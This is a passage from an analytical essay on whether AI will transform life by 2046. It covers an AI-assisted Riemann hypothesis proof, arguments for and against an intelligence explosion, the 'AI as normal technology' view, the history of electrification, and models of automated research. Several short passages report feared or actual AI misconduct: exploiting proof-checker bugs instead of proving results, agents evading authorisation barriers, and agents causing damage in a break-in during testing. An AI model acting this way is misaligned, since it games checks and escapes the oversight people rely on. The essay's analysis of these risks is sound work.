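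A flaw could survive only if all of these programs had missed it. There was some reason for concern, because by 2026 AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people feared that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The volunteers then used this checker. He has not seen an AI try to exploit such a bug without being told to.

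The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require that a proof be published, that two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human fully understands the proof yet. This lack of understanding matters for mathematics, but it does not weaken the evidence that an AI helped to find a true and very difficult result.

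How much the AI did alone is less certain. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it without him. Alpöge's own account, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports this. He chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and proposed a step he thought would astonish other mathematicians.

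Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. The analogy is weak in that Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use for programming and office work. It is stronger in that Claude relied on specialized tools, namely Lean and Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, which many people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have no such library, and nobody can check a business plan step by step the way Lean checks a proof.

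Yudkowsky draws almost the same boundary and reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argues that a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back in other fields, although it still needs their specialised knowledge and know-how. Wang has products to sell, but his view is compatible with much of what Marcus says. If AI lacks know-how in other fields, its success in mathematics does not provide it.

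The results do refute the idea that language models, even with good tools, cannot produce important new knowledge. Forecasters had not expected them. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Untidy work and robots

AI is much less impressive at work without a clear test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Zvi thinks AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing, although some users disagree. In *AI #197* (December), he judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

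Agents can improve quickly despite these weaknesses. When METR introduced time horizons in 2025, it rated its tasks for messiness, which included unclear feedback and surroundings that change during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their scores on them rose at a similar rate. All of METR's tasks were much less messy than running a department, where the goal may change and nobody scores the result for a year.

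Robots are further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside their training data, though not reliably. Nineteen months later, Erdil still listed folding laundry at roughly human speed as a prediction for 2027. This slow progress is good evidence against full automation in the next few years. It is weaker evidence against AGI, unless LeCun is right that a mind must understand the physical world before it can reason well about anything else.

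Self-driving cars are the best precedent for the view that AGI is more than twenty years away. In 2016 Allyn-Feuer predicted that rare situations would keep fully driverless cars from becoming a commercial reality by 2021, the year several carmakers had promised them. By then Waymo was running driverless taxis in part of Phoenix, but nobody could buy a fully driverless car. If most office work has as many rare situations as driving does, AI could take a decade or more to master the last few per cent of that work.

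The ability to learn on the job could take even longer to develop. Researchers first described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and 37 years later they still have no general solution. For most of that time, however, no AI system was capable enough for the problem to cost anyone much money. AI companies now have a strong commercial reason to solve it, and they may not need a complete solution if better notes and frequent retraining can do most of what human memory does.

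## The case that machine intelligence will not explode

AI could gain every ability it now lacks and still improve no faster than it does today. Several philosophers and computer scientists expect something like this. They accept that machines may one day match people, but doubt that they will then improve themselves faster and faster. Most of the dispute is about one assumption in Good's argument, which David Chalmers made explicit by writing the argument out as premises.

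### The argument in premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than any person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
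4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still expect nothing unusual before 2046.

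Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should manage it too. Both arguments suggest that human-level AI is possible, but neither gives a precise date.

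For the second premise, Chalmers relies on *extendible methods*, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Machine learning looks extendible because people can improve the learning algorithm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that learning algorithms have improved slowly and that systems often reach a limit that no adjustment will overcome. He was writing in the mid-2010s. Companies have since overcome many such limits with larger models and new training methods, so events have favoured Chalmers on this point.

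The third premise describes the explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After *n* generations, intelligence has multiplied by at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence.

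### Whether the gains would keep up

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. His main example is Alan Turing, whose ability to design machines he considers only slightly greater than an average person's. Turing nevertheless designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportionate for dozens of generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability differ. It is also doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything, which is the ability that has to grow.

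Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with people who predict an explosion, because sustained accelerating growth is rare. A model published in 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off. This failure is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but the population still grew about fivefold after 1900, and that growth changed human life.

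Thorstad also sets a high bar for what counts as an explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which he treats as too slow to qualify. Yet machines a thousand times more intelligent than today's would surely disrupt human life by 2046, if such a number means anything. So even if he is right that intelligence will not explode, human life could still be disrupted within twenty years.

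Thorstad's most substantial objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems, so automated researchers would face it too.

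The pace of progress depends on how much effort goes in as well as on how hard the problems are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence rises as design effort divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. He suggested that recalcitrance falls as systems improve, and supported this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind chips grew enormously. His correction is sound and removes Bostrom's main historical evidence. But it also means that chips kept doubling in capacity for four decades despite steeply diminishing returns, because companies kept adding researchers and money. Training a human researcher takes decades, whereas a company can run as many copies of an automated one as its chips allow. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion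 only if the problems get harder faster than the effort grows.

Walsh describes a system that improves itself forever, each time by half as much as before, yet never doubles its intelligence. This result depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. The table shows the outcome for different rates, assuming a first gain of 10%.

| Each percentage gain, compared with the one before | Final level, as a multiple of the first |
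|---|---|
| The same | No limit |
| 1% smaller (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on) | About 17,000 |
| 5% smaller | About 7 |
| Half as large | About 1.2 |

All three of the lower rows have diminishing returns. In one, growth stops almost at once, while in another it goes far beyond human level before it levels off. The observation that ideas get harder to find is compatible with any of them, so only measurements of AI research can settle which applies. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but he objects to claims of growth across many orders of magnitude.

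### Bottlenecks, speed and copies

One slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm became instant and the other tenth took as long as before, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Thorstad expects AI to meet such bottlenecks especially in hardware, because better chips require mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This argument is strong against a thousandfold acceleration but weak against a tenfold one, which would fit ten years of progress into a single year.

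Physical and mathematical limits are also reasons to doubt an explosion. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and that packing them more tightly makes chips overheat. Walsh adds that some mathematical problems are beyond any computer, and that the difficulty of others grows faster than computers improve. But people face the same mathematical limits, and an AI only has to do better than people. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence, and Walsh also sees no reason to think it did.

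Walsh also argues that speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good argument against expecting faster chips alone to produce AGI. It is weaker once AI can do research, because a faster researcher gets more done. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its best ideas were no deeper than theirs, he thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

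The Manhattan Project also had to produce uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not have done in a second. The biologist Hendrik Luuk models this constraint in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk assumes that intelligence affects only which idea a researcher tests next, and that a test takes the same time whoever runs it. In the model, an ordinary researcher spots the best idea 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random, while a superintelligent one spots it 90% of the time. If one idea in ten is good, the ordinary researcher succeeds in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, of tests. The superintelligent one succeeds in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91%, and so progresses 4.8 times as fast. The advantage stays below nine times (90% divided by 10%), however rare good ideas become.

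This ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions, under which researchers cannot run tests in parallel, devise quicker ones or copy themselves. He accepts that the constraint is weaker in purely digital work, where tests are fast. Only some of AI research is like this, since checking a program may take seconds but training a large model takes months.

How well copies would work together is also an open question. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. One excellent researcher may likewise achieve more than a thousand average ones. Yudkowsky, who uses this example, blames the slowness of human speech, which would not limit machines that can exchange data directly.

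### Whether a system can improve its own ability to learn

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning made computers much better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition did not improve deep learning, so human researchers had to do that. People also find it far easier to master a new skill than to become better learners in general, and average IQ scores have risen by only about three points a decade.

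The difference disappears when the task is AI research. A system that can program and design experiments can work on its successor's algorithm, which a speech recogniser cannot do. AI companies already use their models this way, though people still direct most of the research.

A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a better test of the argument. If teachers can teach teaching, then a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion should follow, but nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests this is because human brains have limited capacity and because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI designers can get around the first problem by building a larger learner. The second remains unless the proportionality thesis holds, and Chalmers says he has no decisive argument for that thesis.

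### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the first ARC test, made a more radical objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. In his view, most of our ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he founded.

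Chollet concluded that general intelligence does not exist from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. But most possible problems have no pattern, and the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule does well with any coin whose bias is constant, and only slightly worse than a guess of 50% with a fair coin. A person is more general than the rule, and would also notice if a coin alternated between heads and tails. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem does not show that human intelligence is the most general possible.

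Yudkowsky's best example of intelligence without a human upbringing is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. Go was an easy case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won. No such simulator exists for medicine or politics. Language models avoid part of this problem by learning from much of what people have written. That supports Chollet's view that intelligence draws on culture, but it also means that a new AI needn't spend centuries building its own.

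Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Science gives researchers better tools for doing science, yet he thinks it advances at a steady, linear pace. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that recursive self-improvement is real, but improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy improves itself and has grown exponentially. That refutes the claim of linear progress, but growth of a few per cent a year is hardly an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent pace of science, but blamed it on human bureaucracy, which he thought would not affect a single unified machine. He gave little evidence for this.

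### Whether intelligence can be measured

So far, both sides have treated intelligence as a quantity that can double. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. Walsh makes the same point by noting that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The choice of scale for measuring intelligence weakens Thorstad's last objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields. But chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, a logarithmic scale. A player rated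 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points as the opponent, and one rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning, so the chess and Go results cannot show that intelligence grew slowly.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons, which have grown exponentially since 2022, partly meet that challenge. But they measure the length of tasks that AI can complete, and companies' spending on AI also grew enormously over those years, so they do not show that progress was becoming easier.

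The New Atlantis quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's view that intelligence has no single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, also denies that intelligence is a single linear quantity. On that view, even an outstanding AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and success in one field does not guarantee success in another. This fits AI in 2026, which can prove famous theorems but still writes badly.

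Chalmers restates his argument without the word "intelligence". This version assumes that people can give machines more of some ability, such as programming, than they have themselves, and that having more of it makes the machines better at creating systems with still more. It also assumes that this ability is linked to others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Both claims are definite enough to be true or false, and the second may well be the weaker. A company could automate programming and get ever better machine programmers that were no better at running a hospital. Chalmers replies that the programmers would only have to be good at *creating* a system that could run one. Davidson and Reed disagree about whether they could do so without data from hospitals.

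### Intelligence and power

Chollet noted that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom have exceptional power, and inferred that a superhuman brain would not have it either. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly alike, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a very different mind could do. Nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon. The reply is fair, but people ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as the astronauts and could not build rockets. The Moon landing required intelligence, but it also required knowledge and industry that took millennia to build up.

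Thorstad uses the gap between intelligence and power to argue against fears of human extinction. If AI improves gradually, rivals and governments have more time to respond, and it would be hard for a system without overwhelming abilities to destroy humanity. He notes that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not cause extinction. But it would kill far more than 1% of humanity, the threshold for catastrophe used here, so his argument is much less reassuring about disasters of that size.

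Power need not come from intelligence. Luuk separates intelligence from knowledge and from *control*, the actions that a system has the access and permission to take. An AI of modest ability can do great harm if people put it in charge of something important. Limited control can also hold back a very intelligent system. In one of Luuk's simulations of digital work, a superintelligent agent made discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when a tenth of the useful steps required slow authorisation. Real agents have sometimes evaded such barriers, which the simulated ones could not do, but most uses of AI in medicine, law and construction will also have to wait for somebody's approval.

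## The case that AI will change daily life slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect several delays, including waits for approval, to slow AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities grow very fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species that acts on its own and that people must contain. Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still sounded fairly abnormal. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection, noting that Narayanan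 himself expects chief executives to leave most of their big decisions to AI. How fast AI changes life matters more than whether it is called normal. Narayanan and Kapoor call their account the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so they leave room for a faster one.

### Four stages and their speeds

Most talk of AI progress concerns new methods, such as large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think a method has to pass through three more stages before it changes how people live. The AI examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website.

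| Stage | Example in AI | Counterpart in electrification | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | The principles of electromagnetism | Ideas, chips and data |
| Products | A code editor with a model built in | Generators and motors | Making the product reliable in one trade |
| Early use | People making simple apps for themselves | A factory swapping its steam engine for a motor | Habits, training and cost |
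| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Factories designed around motors | Reorganising firms, laws and customs |

Suppose the stages take two, five, ten and twenty years, or 37 in all. If automated research made the first stage instant, the total would still be 35 years. These numbers are invented, and real stages overlap, but the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace of AI research matters so little. The whole process would fit into twenty years only if the later stages became shorter.

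Products take a long time to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. A program that teaches itself a board game can play millions of games against itself in hours, because losing does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since a better car can drive on more roads and collect more data. But each round of testing puts people at risk, so companies could expand it only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

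Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what AI can do and what people can depend on it to do. Both later co-authored a paper on AI agents. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the paper proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

### Costly errors and unwritten knowledge

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from software that predicts what will happen to people or what they will do, such as whether a child will suffer abuse or a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the about 50 uses they compiled relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and they found none that used the methods behind modern language models. They attribute this mainly to safety concerns, since a complicated model is harder to test for every situation in which it may be used.

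Their best example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis very well in old records, because doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, but it didn't help warn a doctor who had not yet noticed anything wrong.

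The case shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt such tools, but also that they sometimes aren't. The evidence from the list of 50 has another weakness. With a few dozen facts about each person, a complicated model may predict only slightly better than a simple one, so agencies may have had little to gain by switching. A system that diagnosed illness much better than doctors would give hospitals a far stronger reason to change.

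Unwritten knowledge slows the spread of AI even where mistakes do little harm. Tom Reed applied this objection to AI research, but Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to the whole economy. If most of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads, an AI has to learn by working there, and what it learns in one insurance office may be of limited use in the next. Firms may also refuse to share their records with an AI company, and privacy law sometimes forbids it. Copies of an AI could learn thousands of jobs at once, but only after each organisation had agreed to let them in.

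Learning new things about people takes time because, as Luuk points out, a five-year drug trial takes five years however clever the researcher is. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let AI speed this up by experimenting on people on a much larger scale.

### Who stays in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that, as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of people's jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking their work. They compare this with factories, where most people once worked with their hands and many now supervise machines. Automating a task also makes its product cheaper, so people move to tasks that machines can't yet do and that therefore still pay. If this is right, the share of adults in paid work need not fall much by 2046, even though the work would be very different.

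They oppose having a person approve every action, because a reviewer with hundreds of decisions an hour soon starts approving them without checking. They propose ordinary engineering safeguards instead. An AI should have access only to what it needs for the job, its actions should be reversible where possible, and it should stop automatically when it crosses a set limit. Regulators introduced new automatic limits of this kind after automated trading contributed to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

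Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo had the most cautious reputation and the most success, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. Self-interest works best where accidents are visible and the public can tell who caused them. Where the harm falls on strangers, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation, as with food and mine safety. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it gives little reassurance about a lasting loss of control over armed forces.

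### How factories took to electric motors

People who expect AI to change daily life slowly use electrification as their main precedent. In a factory of the 1870s, one steam engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The shaft had to turn all day even if only one machine was in use. Machines that needed the most power had to be near the engine, regardless of the order of the work, and factories had several floors to keep the shafts shorter.

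Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached about half only around 1920. Many of the first factory owners to use them replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which made little difference to the factory's output.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the rest, and managers could arrange machines in the order a product passed through them. Factories could spread out on a single floor with cranes overhead. Firms also had to hire and train differently, because workers had more freedom in how they worked. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, up from about 1% a year or less in the 1910s. In 1990, the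 economic historian Paul David used this long delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then, and Narayanan and Kapoor draw on his account.

The owners who waited had sensible reasons. Their old buildings and shafts still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and nobody yet knew the best way to lay out an electric factory. Engineers learned this by trying different arrangements in different industries.

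How far this precedent supports the sceptic depends on how fast AI spreads compared with electricity. The year 2046 will be about 24 years after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The same point after Edison's power station opened was 1906, when most factories still ran on steam. If AI spreads twice as fast as electricity did, 2046 corresponds to 1930, when most of the change in factories had happened. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, makes 2046 correspond to 1916 if AI spreads at the same speed as electricity. Doubling the speed, which nobody can rule out, therefore matters more than the details of the history.

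Even complete electrification might not count as disruption by the markers used here. The American economy grew by roughly 4% a year in the 1920s, well short of 10%, so a technology can be as important as electricity and still leave growth within the range people are used to.

### Daily life before and after 1970

The economist Robert Gordon gives another reason to expect modest change in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), which compares how Americans lived in 1870, 1970 and the present. In 1870 almost no home had running water or an indoor toilet, and none had electricity. People lit their rooms with candles or oil lamps and travelled locally on foot or by horse. By 1970 nearly every home had water, electric light and a refrigerator, most families had a car, and people could cross the country by jet in an afternoon.

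Someone from 1970 would find today's kitchens, cars and aeroplanes familiar. The large changes since then have been in communication, entertainment and the handling of information. Gains in American life expectancy have also slowed. Life expectancy rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 71 in 1970, but has risen only about eight years since.

Computers and the internet are the technologies most like AI, and they reached nearly everyone after 1970, during Gordon's slow period. That is good evidence that better handling of information doesn't by itself transform how people eat, travel or keep warm, but weaker evidence about AI that could do research. Gordon thinks growth slowed largely because inventions such as running water and electric light can happen only once. If AI produced new medical treatments and capable robots, its effects might be closer to those of the inventions before 1970.

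Some of the earlier changes were quick once they had begun. The share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third in 1920 to about two-thirds in 1930. A family that got electric light, a radio and a car in that decade would have said that life had changed quickly, even if change had been slow in the forty years before.

In Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* (2010), Annalee Newitz argues that great inventions solve some problems and cause others, and that a future in which everything is simply better resembles heaven more than history. Newitz calls penicillin a "Singularity-level technology" because it cured diseases that had killed people for centuries. But bacteria evolved resistance, and doctors now have to treat infections that penicillin and related drugs helped to create. Industrial machinery likewise brought pollution and wretched cities that its early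 admirers had not foreseen.

This is a good argument that technology won't bring paradise, but it hardly shows that life will go undisturbed, because Newitz also says that industry changed the planet almost beyond recognition. The claim that penicillin left people "just as vulnerable" in the long term is too strong as well. Resistant infections are a serious problem, but most bacterial infections remain treatable.

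The history of penicillin is hard to reconcile with the case for slow change. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and chemists and drug companies took some fifteen years to learn to produce it in quantity. American pharmacies were selling it by 1945, and doctors adopted it almost at once because they already knew how to give patients drugs and didn't need to rebuild their hospitals. How quickly AI spreads may depend on whether it is more like a motor, which needs a new factory, or a drug, which fits into existing practice.

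### Whether AI could spread faster than electricity

A company can offer a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day because software, unlike electricity, needs no new wiring. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from changing how one works. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Instant delivery removes one of the delays that electricity faced, but people still have to reorganize their work, which was the step that took factory owners longest.

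The strongest reply is that AI could help with its own adoption. A motor couldn't redesign a factory around itself, but a sufficiently capable AI could study how a firm works, write software to connect its systems, draft a new division of labour and train staff to use it. Most of the forty years went on working out what to do with motors, which is cognitive work that AGI could by definition do. AI would still need permission and have to try its plans in practice, but a firm might get through ten failed plans in two years instead of twenty, particularly if other firms' AI systems had already made the same mistakes.

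Firms might not need to reorganise much to use AGI. They already take on new staff by giving them an account, a manager and some work, and letting them ask questions. An AI that could learn a job this way would pick up unwritten knowledge as a new employee does. This argument depends on AI gaining that ability. Present systems lack it, which leads Karpathy and others to put AGI some way off.

New firms can also avoid the problem, because a company that starts with AI doing most of the work has no old departments to reorganise. If it offers the same service for a fifth of the price, its rivals must change or close. Starting a software company takes weeks, much less time than building an electric factory took. The argument works well for accounting, translation or customer service, but is much weaker for hospitals, schools and courts, where a newcomer needs licences and public trust and users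 seldom choose on price.

Competition deserves less weight than it often gets in this debate, because it would probably do more to shorten the last part of AI's spread than the first. Factory owners in 1900 had competitors too, and electrification still took decades, because a firm can't lose customers to a better way of working that no one has found yet. The pressure became much greater once a few firms had shown what an electric factory could do.

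The slow view is least convincing about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, when people put a system to use, and much less in development. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit that division well, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before any customer had to adopt anything. An attacker who uses AI to design a weapon doesn't need customers to adopt it either, and won't wait for regulators to approve the system as a hospital might.

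### Where the two camps agree

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*. But later that year they published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds what they called strong AGI, which would not be normal if built and deployed soon. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests before long, though it might still fail at everyday tasks. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people give it, that it should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

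The agreement makes the dispute narrower than the two titles suggest. If strong AGI arrived in 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect it to spread as slowly as electricity did. They doubt it will arrive that soon, because they think AI can learn most jobs only by being used in them, which takes time. Much of their case for slow effects is therefore also a case that full AGI will come late. A reader who thinks a laboratory could build AGI without that experience has less reason to accept the rest of their case.

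In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he thinks no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. He does expect the jobs of the future to be radically different.

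Narayanan gave more detail in September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude leads. He wrote that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, and that neither is the same as automating a whole process, making faster progress, or starting an intelligence explosion. He cited programming as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

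METR's November report on Anthropic provides evidence on part of this chain. If AI is the main reason for the doubled pace that METR found, automation did speed up progress in at least one company, which counts against using programming as the default precedent. But Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also warned the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks and not to "messy" ones, which is the division Narayanan would expect.

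The later steps in his argument are largely unaddressed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. It therefore cannot settle whether AI would then master fields whose data lies outside the laboratory, which is where Davidson and Reed disagree. Tadepalli finds it plausible that AI would face an obstacle in those fields, but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

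Narayanan does not think firms should test the last link. He sees the remaining human work in AI research as a safeguard as well as a bottleneck, because it gives people chances to notice problems and intervene. Closed-loop research, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, would remove those chances. He thinks regulating such research would be better than limiting computing power.

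## Whether automated AI research would keep speeding itself up

Thorstad's main objection to an intelligence explosion was that good ideas get harder to find. Few people who model AI research deny this, but they disagree about whether automated researchers would multiply fast enough to make up for it. Most of them start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, the answer depends on how two numbers compare, and nobody has measured either number well.

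### The model and three worked cases

The quantity that grows in the model is *software efficiency*, written *A*. If a new training method lets a company build an equally capable AI with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. Its growth rate depends on research effort, *E*, and on how far the field has already come:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Twice as many researchers make fewer than twice as many discoveries, because some of them work on the same ideas. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes efficiency grow about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises.

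While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI can do all of it, effort depends on how many AI researchers a company's chips can run. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As software improves, the growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

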